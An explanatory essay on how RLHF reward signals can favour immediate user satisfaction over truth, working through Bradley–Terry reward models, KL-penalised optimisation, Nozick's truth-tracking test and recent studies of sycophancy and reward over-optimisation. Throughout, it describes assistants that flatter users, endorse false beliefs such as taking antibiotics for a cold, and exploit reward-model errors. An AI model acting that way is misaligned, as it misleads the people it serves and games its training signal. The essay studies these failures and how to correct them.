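# Do reward signals need criteria of truth to avoid optimising for immediate satisfaction?

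## Reward, satisfaction and truth

A reward signal is a number that scores a learning system's output, and developers train the system to increase it. Most AI chat assistants go through a stage of this training. Developers start with a language model that already writes passable answers, have it write several answers to each prompt, and score each one. They then adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in these terms, and lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the factors that determine the scores.

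A scalar reward has to combine those considerations into a single number, so an answer can become warmer and less accurate without its score changing. If the number mostly reflects how pleased people are while they read, training can favour sycophancy, which means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when it conflicts with fact or sound judgment. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, which Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, sycophancy occurred in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

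A user with a cold might tell an assistant that antibiotics left over from last winter will clear it up by the weekend. This is a common misconception. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria. The assistant can agree, wish the user a quick recovery and suggest taking the pills with food, or it can correct the user, who was hoping for a different answer.

### From comparisons to a policy

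The standard way to produce the numbers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes three steps, based on the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022.

Developers first teach a text-completing model to answer questions by having it imitate good answers (about 10,000 of them in the InstructGPT recipe). The resulting model is called a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. This policy, before any reward training, is the base policy.

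Next come the comparisons. Human raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer; for InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. From these choices the developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, to predict which answer people would prefer. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), its prediction is

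P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that raters are predicted to split evenly. A 1-point lead for A means a predicted 73% chance that a rater chooses A, and a 2-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. This means that no score marks an answer as true, or even as good enough. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, rather than correct, and that both may be wrong.

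There was a good reason to build it this way. RLHF was developed for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for quality. Lambert's example is deciding which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, where preference is all there is to go on. He contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. Preference there stands in for a fact that somebody could have looked up. The same is true of the antibiotics example, but plain RLHF handles it the same way as the poems.

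In the last step the developers train the policy to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for leaving the base policy. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, base policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's (it is zero when they are identical), and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Push a policy hard enough against it and the score keeps climbing while the usefulness of the answers peaks and then falls, a pattern that Lambert calls over-optimisation.

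The best policy under this objective gives each answer its base probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the base policy corrects the user with the cold 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreement in 73% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 1 point.

| Penalty β | Probability that the policy agrees |
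|---|---|
| Base policy, no reward training | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

Optimisation pressure is how far training pushes the policy towards high-reward answers, and here it rises as β falls. The raters preferred the flattering answer by a little under three to one, but the policy in the bottom row gives it almost every time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can also turn a modest preference among raters into a near-certainty in the system that learns from them. If the raters had preferred the correction, the same arithmetic would have favoured it, so the optimiser itself has no bias towards flattery.

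In ordinary reinforcement learning, such as training a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, an episode runs over many steps, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. In standard RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and developers usually apply no discount. The reward still leaves out later effects, because the episode ends with the answer, before the user has taken any pills. Developers can treat a longer conversation as a longer episode, but the rest of the user's week remains outside it unless someone reports back.

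### Four things the number might stand for

A reward meant to reflect "how good" an answer is could be measuring at least four different quantities. The first is immediate satisfaction, or how pleased the user or rater is before the consequences are known. The second is the user's later judgment, once they have had time to think or find out more. The third is true utility, or how well the user fares after the consequences of acting on the answer have arrived. The fourth is whether the answer is true. These quantities are often correlated, which is why a crude reward works as well as it does, but any two of them can diverge.

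A user's immediate satisfaction can differ from their later judgment. A user may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that agrees antibiotics will help their cold, then want to withdraw it after a pharmacist tells them that antibiotics do nothing for colds. Satisfaction can also differ from truth, since the pharmacist's correction is accurate but annoys the user.

A real case suggests that user satisfaction and true utility can diverge. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after users in a small trial had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company's account includes no measure of how users fared, so the case supports a well-founded worry about their welfare more than it demonstrates a loss. It does show that the developers stopped treating user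 approval as decisive.

Later judgment is a better guide than first impressions, but it can also be wrong. The user who took antibiotics for a cold feels well again after a week, as they would have without the pills, but credits the antibiotics and thanks the assistant for its support. The user's later judgment is very positive, although the true utility is slightly negative because they risked side effects for nothing. An answer can also be true when there is no later judgment on which to base a reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never checks. It may be true that the coin landed heads, even though no one will ever be in a position to say so.

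The last pair is true utility and truth. The encyclopedia retells a story from Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher, in which thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water. When they reach the spot, they find water under a rock. Their belief about what they saw was false, but acting on it got them a drink.

True utility matters, since few people want an assistant that recites accurate trivia while they come to harm, but a reward that treats truth only as a means to utility can reinforce lucky mistakes. The travellers were lucky, and a policy that learned from their success would send the next party towards the next mirage. True utility also arrives late and mixed up with everything else that happened to the user that week, as the cold shows, whereas somebody can often check whether a claim is true on the day the assistant makes it.

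### A test borrowed from the theory of knowledge

A reward meant to respond to truth may respond instead to something that usually accompanies it. Philosophers have studied a very similar problem with beliefs. A belief can be true by accident, and most philosophers deny that such a belief is knowledge. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), abridged from his 1981 book, Robert Nozick proposed that to know something is to have a true belief that meets two further conditions. The person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different but the claim were still true. Nozick says that a belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth".

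Nozick uses a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman to show why the second condition is not redundant, even though the belief is already true and the person already holds it. A dictator dies and the newspapers report it, but then all the media falsely deny it. One citizen happens to miss the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have changed his mind like everyone else if he had heard them, so he kept his true belief only by chance.

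This becomes a test for rewards if we replace the belief in Nozick's account with a high reward. An answer that makes a claim should earn the high reward if the claim were true, but not if it were false. For a fair comparison, the test varies only the fact, holds everything else about the answer fixed, including how pleasing and persuasive it is, and checks whether the reward changes. A truth-tracking criterion is a part of the reward that passes this test.

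This test, applied to the agreeable answer about antibiotics, keeps the wording the same but imagines a world in which bacteria cause colds and the pills work. The user's immediate thumbs-up would not change, because the user is equally pleased in both worlds. A score from someone who checks the answer against a medical reference would rise, because the reference would have different contents in that world. Asking the user two weeks later whether they have recovered may get a yes in both worlds, so distinguishing them would require a record of how fast the cold went away. Since nobody can change what causes colds, a laboratory version would use pairs of equally polished answers, one true and one false, and check whether they receive different rewards.

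Both halves of the test are necessary. A checker who rejects every claim passes the first half because they never reward a falsehood, but a policy trained on those verdicts learns only to say nothing. The dictator case also has a counterpart in raters who have all read the same false denial and so mark down the one accurate answer.

Choosing what to hold fixed takes some care. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* returns to a case in which Nozick met the same difficulty. A grandmother sees her grandson running about and believes that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him indoors and told her he was fine, as a sycophantic assistant would. She seems to know that he is well, yet she would have believed it either way. Nozick's remedy was to hold her method fixed. If he had been ill and she had still judged by looking at him, she would have noticed. Barrington objects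 that nothing settles how finely to describe a method. If the method is described as "watching him zip around", the evidence can no longer vary, so no belief ever passes the test.

Rewards face a similar danger. The test holds constant how the answer strikes its reader, but it has to let anything else the judge can draw on vary, such as a reference work, the result of running code, or a doctor's training. A judge who has only the impression the answer makes will rightly fail the test every time.

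A larger objection to Nozick is that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists now reject his first condition as a requirement on knowledge. The chief reason is that it has the odd implication that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. This objection matters little here because the test describes a property of the reward and does not claim that the system being trained "knows" anything. The test also concerns ordinary errors about colds, dates and computer code, and people training an assistant have no interest in whether the reward would change if a demon ran the world.

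The table shows the scores that four replies to the user with the cold would get under two pure rewards, where 1 is high and 0 is low.

| | Pleasing | Unpleasing |
|---|---|---|
| True | "You will probably be over it soon without any pills." Satisfaction reward 1, truth-tracking reward 1 | "Antibiotics do nothing for a cold." Satisfaction reward 0, truth-tracking reward 1 |
| False | "Good plan, they will clear it up by the weekend." Satisfaction reward 1, truth-tracking reward 0 | "Without antibiotics a cold lasts for months." Satisfaction reward 0, truth-tracking reward 0 |

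The two rewards agree on welcome truths and unwelcome falsehoods, so a developer whose test prompts produced only those answers could not tell which reward was in use. The rewards disagree on unwelcome truths and welcome falsehoods, and prompts in which a user states a misconception often produce these. Welcome truths show that honesty and kindness are often compatible, and part of an assistant's skill is finding a reply that has both. If such a reply always existed, a satisfaction reward would do little harm.

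### Collapse

A reward can include a criterion of truth and still favour answers that only look true. Suppose developers hire checkers to mark each answer true or false, and train the policy to earn the mark "true". The checkers have a minute per answer and no reference works. They may do fine on questions about the cold, but on a drug interaction or a point of tax law they go by what they can see, which is a confident tone, a tidy argument and a citation that looks right. They would give a false answer the same mark as a true one if it were equally convincing. Training therefore makes those features more common, whether or not the claims are true.

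Collapse is the failure in which a criterion meant to track truth in fact rewards whatever satisfies its judge. The judge may be a user, an expert or another AI model. What satisfies an expert is usually closer to the truth than what satisfies a tired rater, but wherever the truth and what satisfies the judge still differ, optimisation favours what satisfies the judge.

The question of whether reward signals need criteria of truth divides into three. What makes a reward favour immediate satisfaction? Which changes to the reward, or to when people give it, correct this? And can anyone specify such a correction so that it still works once a policy is trained against it, or does the policy just learn another way to please a judge?

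## How raters' preference for agreement becomes a reward for agreement

A policy that learns to flatter must get that bias from its scores, which come from people's choices, because the optimiser has no bias of its own towards flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the fullest measurements of how people respond to flattery from chat assistants.

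### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

The researchers began by giving 11 language models three collections of personal messages. The first held 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had answered yes. The third held 6,560 statements in which someone mentions doing or planning something harmful, such as superimposing a former supervisor's signature on documents. They then counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

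The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which appears to mean percentage points. On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart shows the models an average of 48 above that baseline. That puts the models at about 87%, whereas a 48% increase would put them at only 58%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero, so the models' 51% cannot be expressed as a percentage increase. On the harmful statements, the models' endorsement rate was 47%, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. On this reading, the models endorsed people asking for ordinary advice more than twice as often as human advisers did, so the paper's wording understates its result.

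These rates need careful interpretation. Those for requests for advice and harmful statements exclude replies that neither clearly affirmed the user's action nor clearly declined to. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted. The human rate of zero on the Reddit posts follows from the researchers' choice of posts that the community had condemned, although the result held up with other human judges. The models are also old. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), dates the tests to March–August 2025 and lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a version of GPT‑4o from before the update that OpenAI withdrew, and seven open-weight models.

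The three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, bear more directly on rewards because they show how people rate an assistant that takes their side. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which the community had sided against the poster. They then read one reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. Everyone then rated, on 7-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The table shows how approval shifted those ratings, compared with disapproval.

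| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Neither a warm, chatty tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to these two ratings. Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. They found that 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

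Participants nevertheless preferred the approving version, rating its replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments they also trusted it 6 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Few seem to have noticed that it was taking their side. According to the preprint, 7% of those who talked to the approving chatbot and 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one described their chatbot as objective or unbiased without being asked.

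In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the story. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of blanket criticism, and an honest adviser might have scored somewhere in between. Some participants may also have been in the right, in which case being less willing to apologise did no harm. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, since a crowd had already judged them. But the live experiment's design is useful for the question of rewards. Neither chatbot's verdict depended on the facts, so the difference in ratings shows how much higher people rate a chatbot simply for approving of them.

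A reward model learns from comparisons, but each of these participants saw only one chatbot, so their ratings can't be converted directly into preferences. In the live chats, the approving chatbot was rated 0.46 points higher on average. As a rough guide, if ratings follow a bell curve with the spread implied by the paper's confidence interval, a random rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. Strong optimisation can turn even this mild preference into near-certain approval.

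### From choices to scores

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general mathematical account of how raters' bias towards agreement passes from their choices into the reward model, and from there into the policy.

The formula by which a reward model predicts choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry put forward in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Rearranging it gives the difference in scores that a set of choices implies:

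r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and the right-hand side is the log-odds of that choice. If 62% of raters prefer A, the odds are about 1.65 to 1, and A scores about 0.5 points higher than B.

If a user believes that antibiotics will clear up a cold, some possible answers agree with the user and others correct them. Raters can show which of two agreeing answers they prefer, but only their choices in mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can raise agreement as a group above correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the raters' bias on a given prompt as the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer. They compare this bias with the reward gap, which is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices and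 the reward model learns from unlimited data, the reward gap equals the raters' bias.

The average reward can favour correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. Log-odds grow very large when a choice is nearly unanimous, so a few near-unanimous losses for agreement can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that in nine mixed pairs out of ten, raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, while in the tenth the agreeing answer is so reckless that only one rater in a thousand chooses it. Agreement still wins 56% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about −0.24, so the average reward favours correction.

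Real raters will not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The model requires the log-odds of preferring answer A to C to equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C, and people's preferences often don't add up this way. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' bias is positive (0.316) but the best-fitting reward model has a slightly negative gap (−0.066). They also prove a limit on how far this misfit can push the reward gap below the bias. If the fitted model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is at least the bias minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the correction is about 0.22, so a bias of 0.5 would still leave a gap of at least about 0.28.

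The paper offers two explanations for why raters prefer agreement. A rater may choose the answer that feels more supportive of the user without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception and choose the answer that matches it. The second explanation leads to a conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is certain to share the belief, whereas a separate rater may know it is false and has no personal stake in it. The paper doesn't test this conjecture, but it is plausible, and it matters for products that collect a thumbs-up from the user who asked the question.

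### From scores to behaviour

Training then moves the policy towards high scores. Shapira and colleagues use the same objective as Lambert, but their β is one divided by his, so a larger β means more optimisation pressure. For example, their β of 2 corresponds to a penalty of 0.5 in Lambert's formula. In their notation, the weight that multiplies each answer's base probability is e^(βr).

Suppose the base policy agrees with the user about antibiotics 30% of the time. Raters prefer agreement in about 62% of mixed pairs, so the reward gap is 0.5. For simplicity, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correction 0. With β at 2, each agreeing answer gets a weight of e^1, or 2.72, and each correction gets a weight of 1. The total weight is then 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for agreement and 0.7 for correction, so the new policy agrees with the user 0.82 / 1.52 = 54% of the time, up from 30%.

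The paper's first theorem gives the size of this shift in general:

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the answers that the base policy would give. For a yes-or-no property such as agreement, the covariance is the share of answers that have the property, times the share that do not, times the difference in average weight between the two groups. Agreement therefore grows exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight than the others. In the example, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 = 0.36. Dividing by the average weight of 1.52 gives 0.24, a rise of 24 percentage points from 30% to 54%.

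The right-hand column of the next table shows the same base policy with raters who prefer the correction by the same margin, so the gap is −0.5.

| Pressure β | Agreement if raters lean towards it (gap +0.5) | Agreement if raters lean towards correction (gap −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

This is why "RLHF causes sycophancy" is too simple. If a developer responded to sycophancy by weakening the pressure everywhere, flattery would decrease on the prompts in the middle column but increase on those in the right-hand column.

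The formula also implies that, under moderate pressure, a base policy is hard to corrupt if it almost always gives the same kind of answer. The shift scales with the share of agreeing answers times the share of corrections, which is tiny for such a policy. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is practically immune, but this fails under strong pressure because the weights grow exponentially with β. A base policy that agreed 2% of the time would agree about 5% of the time at a β of 2 and 75% of the time at a β of 10.

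When β is small, the sign of the average reward gap is enough to predict the direction of the shift. As β grows, the highest-scoring answers in each group come to dominate. In the example with the reckless answers, training at a β of 2 raises agreement from 30% to 51%, even though agreeing answers score 0.24 lower on average. The reckless tenth of the agreeing answers pulls that average down, but the trained policy no longer gives those answers, and the pleasant nine-tenths remain. A developer who checked only whether agreement scores lower on average would miss the increase.

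### The tilt in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from standard tests and added a user's opinion, either as a suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or as a challenge to a correct answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they had a language model write 128 answers, 64 with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored every answer with each reward model and compared the two groups' average scores.

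The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with suggestions. The share was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The corrections scored higher on the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, where the theory predicts that training will make the policy less sycophantic.

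The measurement has several limitations. The two sets of answers came from different instructions and may differ in style as well as substance. If the agreeing answers sounded more confident or encouraging, a reward model might have scored them higher for that, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the prompts also contain no real falsehood. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also small, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that companies often use much larger ones. The 30 to 40% is therefore good evidence that the tilt is common in public reward models, but not an estimate for any commercial assistant.

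To check that the tilt predicts behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N selection, which applies more optimisation pressure as N grows, without any training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If every answer that agreed with the user with the cold outscored every correction, that user would get agreement whenever at least one of the N answers agreed. If 30% of the policy's answers agree, that happens 51% of the time with two answers, 76% with four and 94% with eight.

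The size of the reward gap does not affect this calculation, because selection uses only the ranking. A consistent lead of a hundredth of a point would have the same effect as a consistent lead of five points. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so the rise is slower. The paper's general formula for the change is N × Cov(agreement, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking carry much weight.

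The researchers split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to a different policy from the one whose answers they had used to measure it. The rate of sycophantic answers rose with N on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. The same policy was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than without it. The best-of-N result is less surprising because the same reward model both measured the tilt and picked the winning answers. But it does show that the tilt carries over from one model's answers to another's, so a developer could measure it before training and identify the prompts likely to encourage sycophancy.

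### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the base policy did, and they prove that there is exactly one. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a falsehood. The right size for the penalty on a given prompt is

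λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

or zero, if that comes out negative. In the running example the weights are e^1 and 1, so the penalty is ½ × ln(e) = 0.5. Agreeing answers now score 0, the same as corrections, and agreement returns to 30%. Among the agreeing answers, and among the corrections, the relative odds stay as RLHF left them, so whatever else the raters taught about clarity or tone survives.

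The penalty removes only the agreement that training added, so three times in ten the model still tells the user with the cold that antibiotics are a good plan. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical, so the paper suggests a single value for all of them. This keeps agreement at the base level only on average, and responses to some prompts may end up more sycophantic than they were before training.

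A larger difficulty is that a developer must know two things before applying it. The first is whether an answer agrees with the user. This is hard to detect because people often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against one may learn to exploit those mistakes. Other researchers have lowered sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, but Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their own version.

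The developer must also know which prompts contain a falsehood, because a penalty applied to every prompt would make the assistant disagree more often with users who are right. Suppose a user says, correctly, that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, the base policy agrees 90% of the time, and the raters have no preference either way. With a β of 2, the same penalty of 0.5 would cut agreement to 77%.

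Shapira's remedy needs its second requirement, that someone has marked the user's belief as false, to pass Nozick's test for tracking the truth. The agreement detector alone fails the test because it would give the same reading for the same reply in a world where antibiotics did cure colds. The penalty responds to the truth only because nobody in that world would have marked the belief as false. The remedy therefore presupposes a criterion of truth for the prompts. This is easy to supply for a common medical misconception, since checking a reference work once covers everyone who shares it. For many of the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, there is nothing to look up, and it is not clear what it would mean to put them on a list of falsehoods.

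### When the reward model is wrong about the raters

The reward model described so far rewards agreement because it correctly predicts that raters prefer it. Reward models also mispredict what raters prefer, and training exploits those errors too.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the standard study of this problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a "gold-standard" reward model, because asking people to rate every answer during training would be far too expensive. They used its judgments as labels to train a second model, the proxy, then optimised policies against the proxy while tracking both models' scores. This let them measure how far a policy can be optimised before over-optimisation sets in.

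For policies trained by reinforcement learning, a simple curve describes the gold score:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d is 7.4. Whatever the constants, the peak comes at about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain has vanished, so a policy can travel a long way past its best point while its measured reward improves.

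The penalty for leaving the base policy limits how far the policy moves. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, it raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones and over-optimised by about the same amount. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits their results, with GPT‑4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

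Over-optimisation and the amplification of sycophancy are easy to confuse, but they call for different repairs. More data and more parameters bring the proxy closer to the gold standard. But if the gold standard is what raters prefer, and raters prefer agreement, even a perfect proxy rewards agreement. The gold-standard score would never fall as the policy became more sycophantic, because the policy would be improving by that standard.

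More recent work complicates the picture from the other side. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that many errors in a reward do no harm and that some speed up learning. They study policy gradient methods, the usual family of algorithms for this kind of training. In the simplest version of their setting, the push on an answer at any moment is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's current average reward)

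A wrong reward therefore does little harm in two cases. The first is when the reward is below the policy's starting average. Training then generally makes the answer less likely, and how far the reward falls below the average makes little difference, unless the answer was actually one of the best. The second is when the policy almost never gives the answer, because the reward's effect is multiplied by the answer's probability.

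The helpful errors are in the scores of mediocre answers. Suppose the policy gives the user with the cold a vague reply about rest and fluids 60% of the time, agrees about the antibiotics 30% of the time and gives a full, clear correction 10% of the time. If the accurate rewards for these replies are 0.5, −1 and 1, the average reward is 0.1. The push on each reply is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the vague reply and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the correction. The policy drifts towards the vague reply because it already gives that reply most often. If a faulty reward model scores the vague reply at −0.5, the average falls to −0.5, the push on the vague reply falls to zero and the push on the correction rises to 0.15. Shang and colleagues prove that the push towards mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily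 long time, so an error that removes it can help.

Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. They conclude that the usual measure of a reward model, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly, is a poor guide because it counts all errors alike. Measures that accounted for how harmful each error was typically better predicted a language model's performance after RLHF, although the correlation could still be weak.

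Neither kind of harmless error describes sycophancy well. In the running example, agreement scores 0.5, well above the average reward of 0.15, and it is far from rare, since the base policy agrees 30% of the time. Even rare flattery is harmless only for a limited amount of training. The proof that improbable answers do not matter requires their starting probability to shrink exponentially with the length of training, and under heavy pressure the policy that started at 2% agreement reached 75%.

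The errors that matter most are therefore high scores for false answers that people like and that the policy already gives fairly often. These errors need not be numerous. Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 1,000 comparisons, 100 of which pair a welcome falsehood with an unwelcome truth. The model scores the falsehood higher in all 100 and the better answer higher in the other 900. Its accuracy is 90%, but a policy trained on it will tell people with colds to take antibiotics. If the raters who labelled the test share the preference for agreement, those 100 errors count as correct and the measured accuracy is 100%.

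## Feedback given at once and feedback given after the outcome

A user who is told that leftover antibiotics will clear up a cold by the weekend may give the answer a thumbs-up right away, both because it was pleasant to read and because they now expect to recover by then. The user bases that expectation largely on the answer itself, so an assistant can earn a higher rating by making a more optimistic prediction, without shortening the cold.

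Asking people to rate a response after they have seen its outcome seems like the natural way to avoid rewarding immediate satisfaction. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback before the GPT‑4o update that it withdrew. Whether later ratings help depends on what is wrong with the early ones. People may care too little about later consequences, or they may predict them badly.

### Discounting, reward and value

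Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time as

total = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of the same reward now.

Suppose that agreement is worth 1 point to the user with the cold on the day, and that the antibiotics then upset their stomach for four days, losing them 0.5 points a day. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is −0.55, so the assistant should not have agreed. With a γ of 0.3, the total is +0.79, so it should have. The two totals use the same facts and differ only in how much the later days count, which can't be determined from a medical reference.

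A higher γ would not repair Tuesday's thumbs-up, in which the user's guess stands in for the later days.

Reward is what a system receives at a given moment, and value is the total reward it can expect from that moment on. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate the difference with chess. A player who cares only about winning gets a reward for checkmate and none for keeping the queen. Keeping the queen still has value because it makes checkmate more likely. People's choices usually reflect both reward and value. Someone choosing between two cars considers how each will age, and someone choosing from a menu may think about their health as well as the taste.

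A rating given at once therefore combines present reward with the rater's estimate of value, and this combination can cause problems even when the estimate is accurate.

### Paying for the prospect of a reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, analyses what happens when a reward already includes anticipated benefit. In its example, a system begins in a common state that gives no reward. It can try to move to an intermediate state, which loses it 1 point per turn, and from there to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. It can also stay in the common or intermediate state indefinitely.

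Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 50. A full circuit then takes 52 turns on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or 0.37 points per turn, which is the best the system can do. The worst outcome is to reach the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 on every turn.

Suppose whoever sets the rewards gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because the goal is only one move away. A full circuit now appears to earn 21 points in 52 turns, or 0.40 per turn, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1 point every turn. A policy that maximises this proxy will stay one move short of the goal, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

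Marklund and colleagues measure the error by how much value is mixed into the reward. In this example the intermediate state has a value about 18.3 points above the common state's, almost as high as the goal's 19.6. A proxy made of 92% true reward and 8% value is enough to make the policy stop at the intermediate state. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to reach again.

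When a system learns a reward from people's choices, the learned reward can include value, meaning the reward expected in the future. A person compares two short clips of behaviour and prefers the one that ends in a more promising position. The standard method assumes that the choice depends only on rewards received during the clips, so it counts the promise of the final position as reward. If each clip shows a single move, the person estimates value accurately and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

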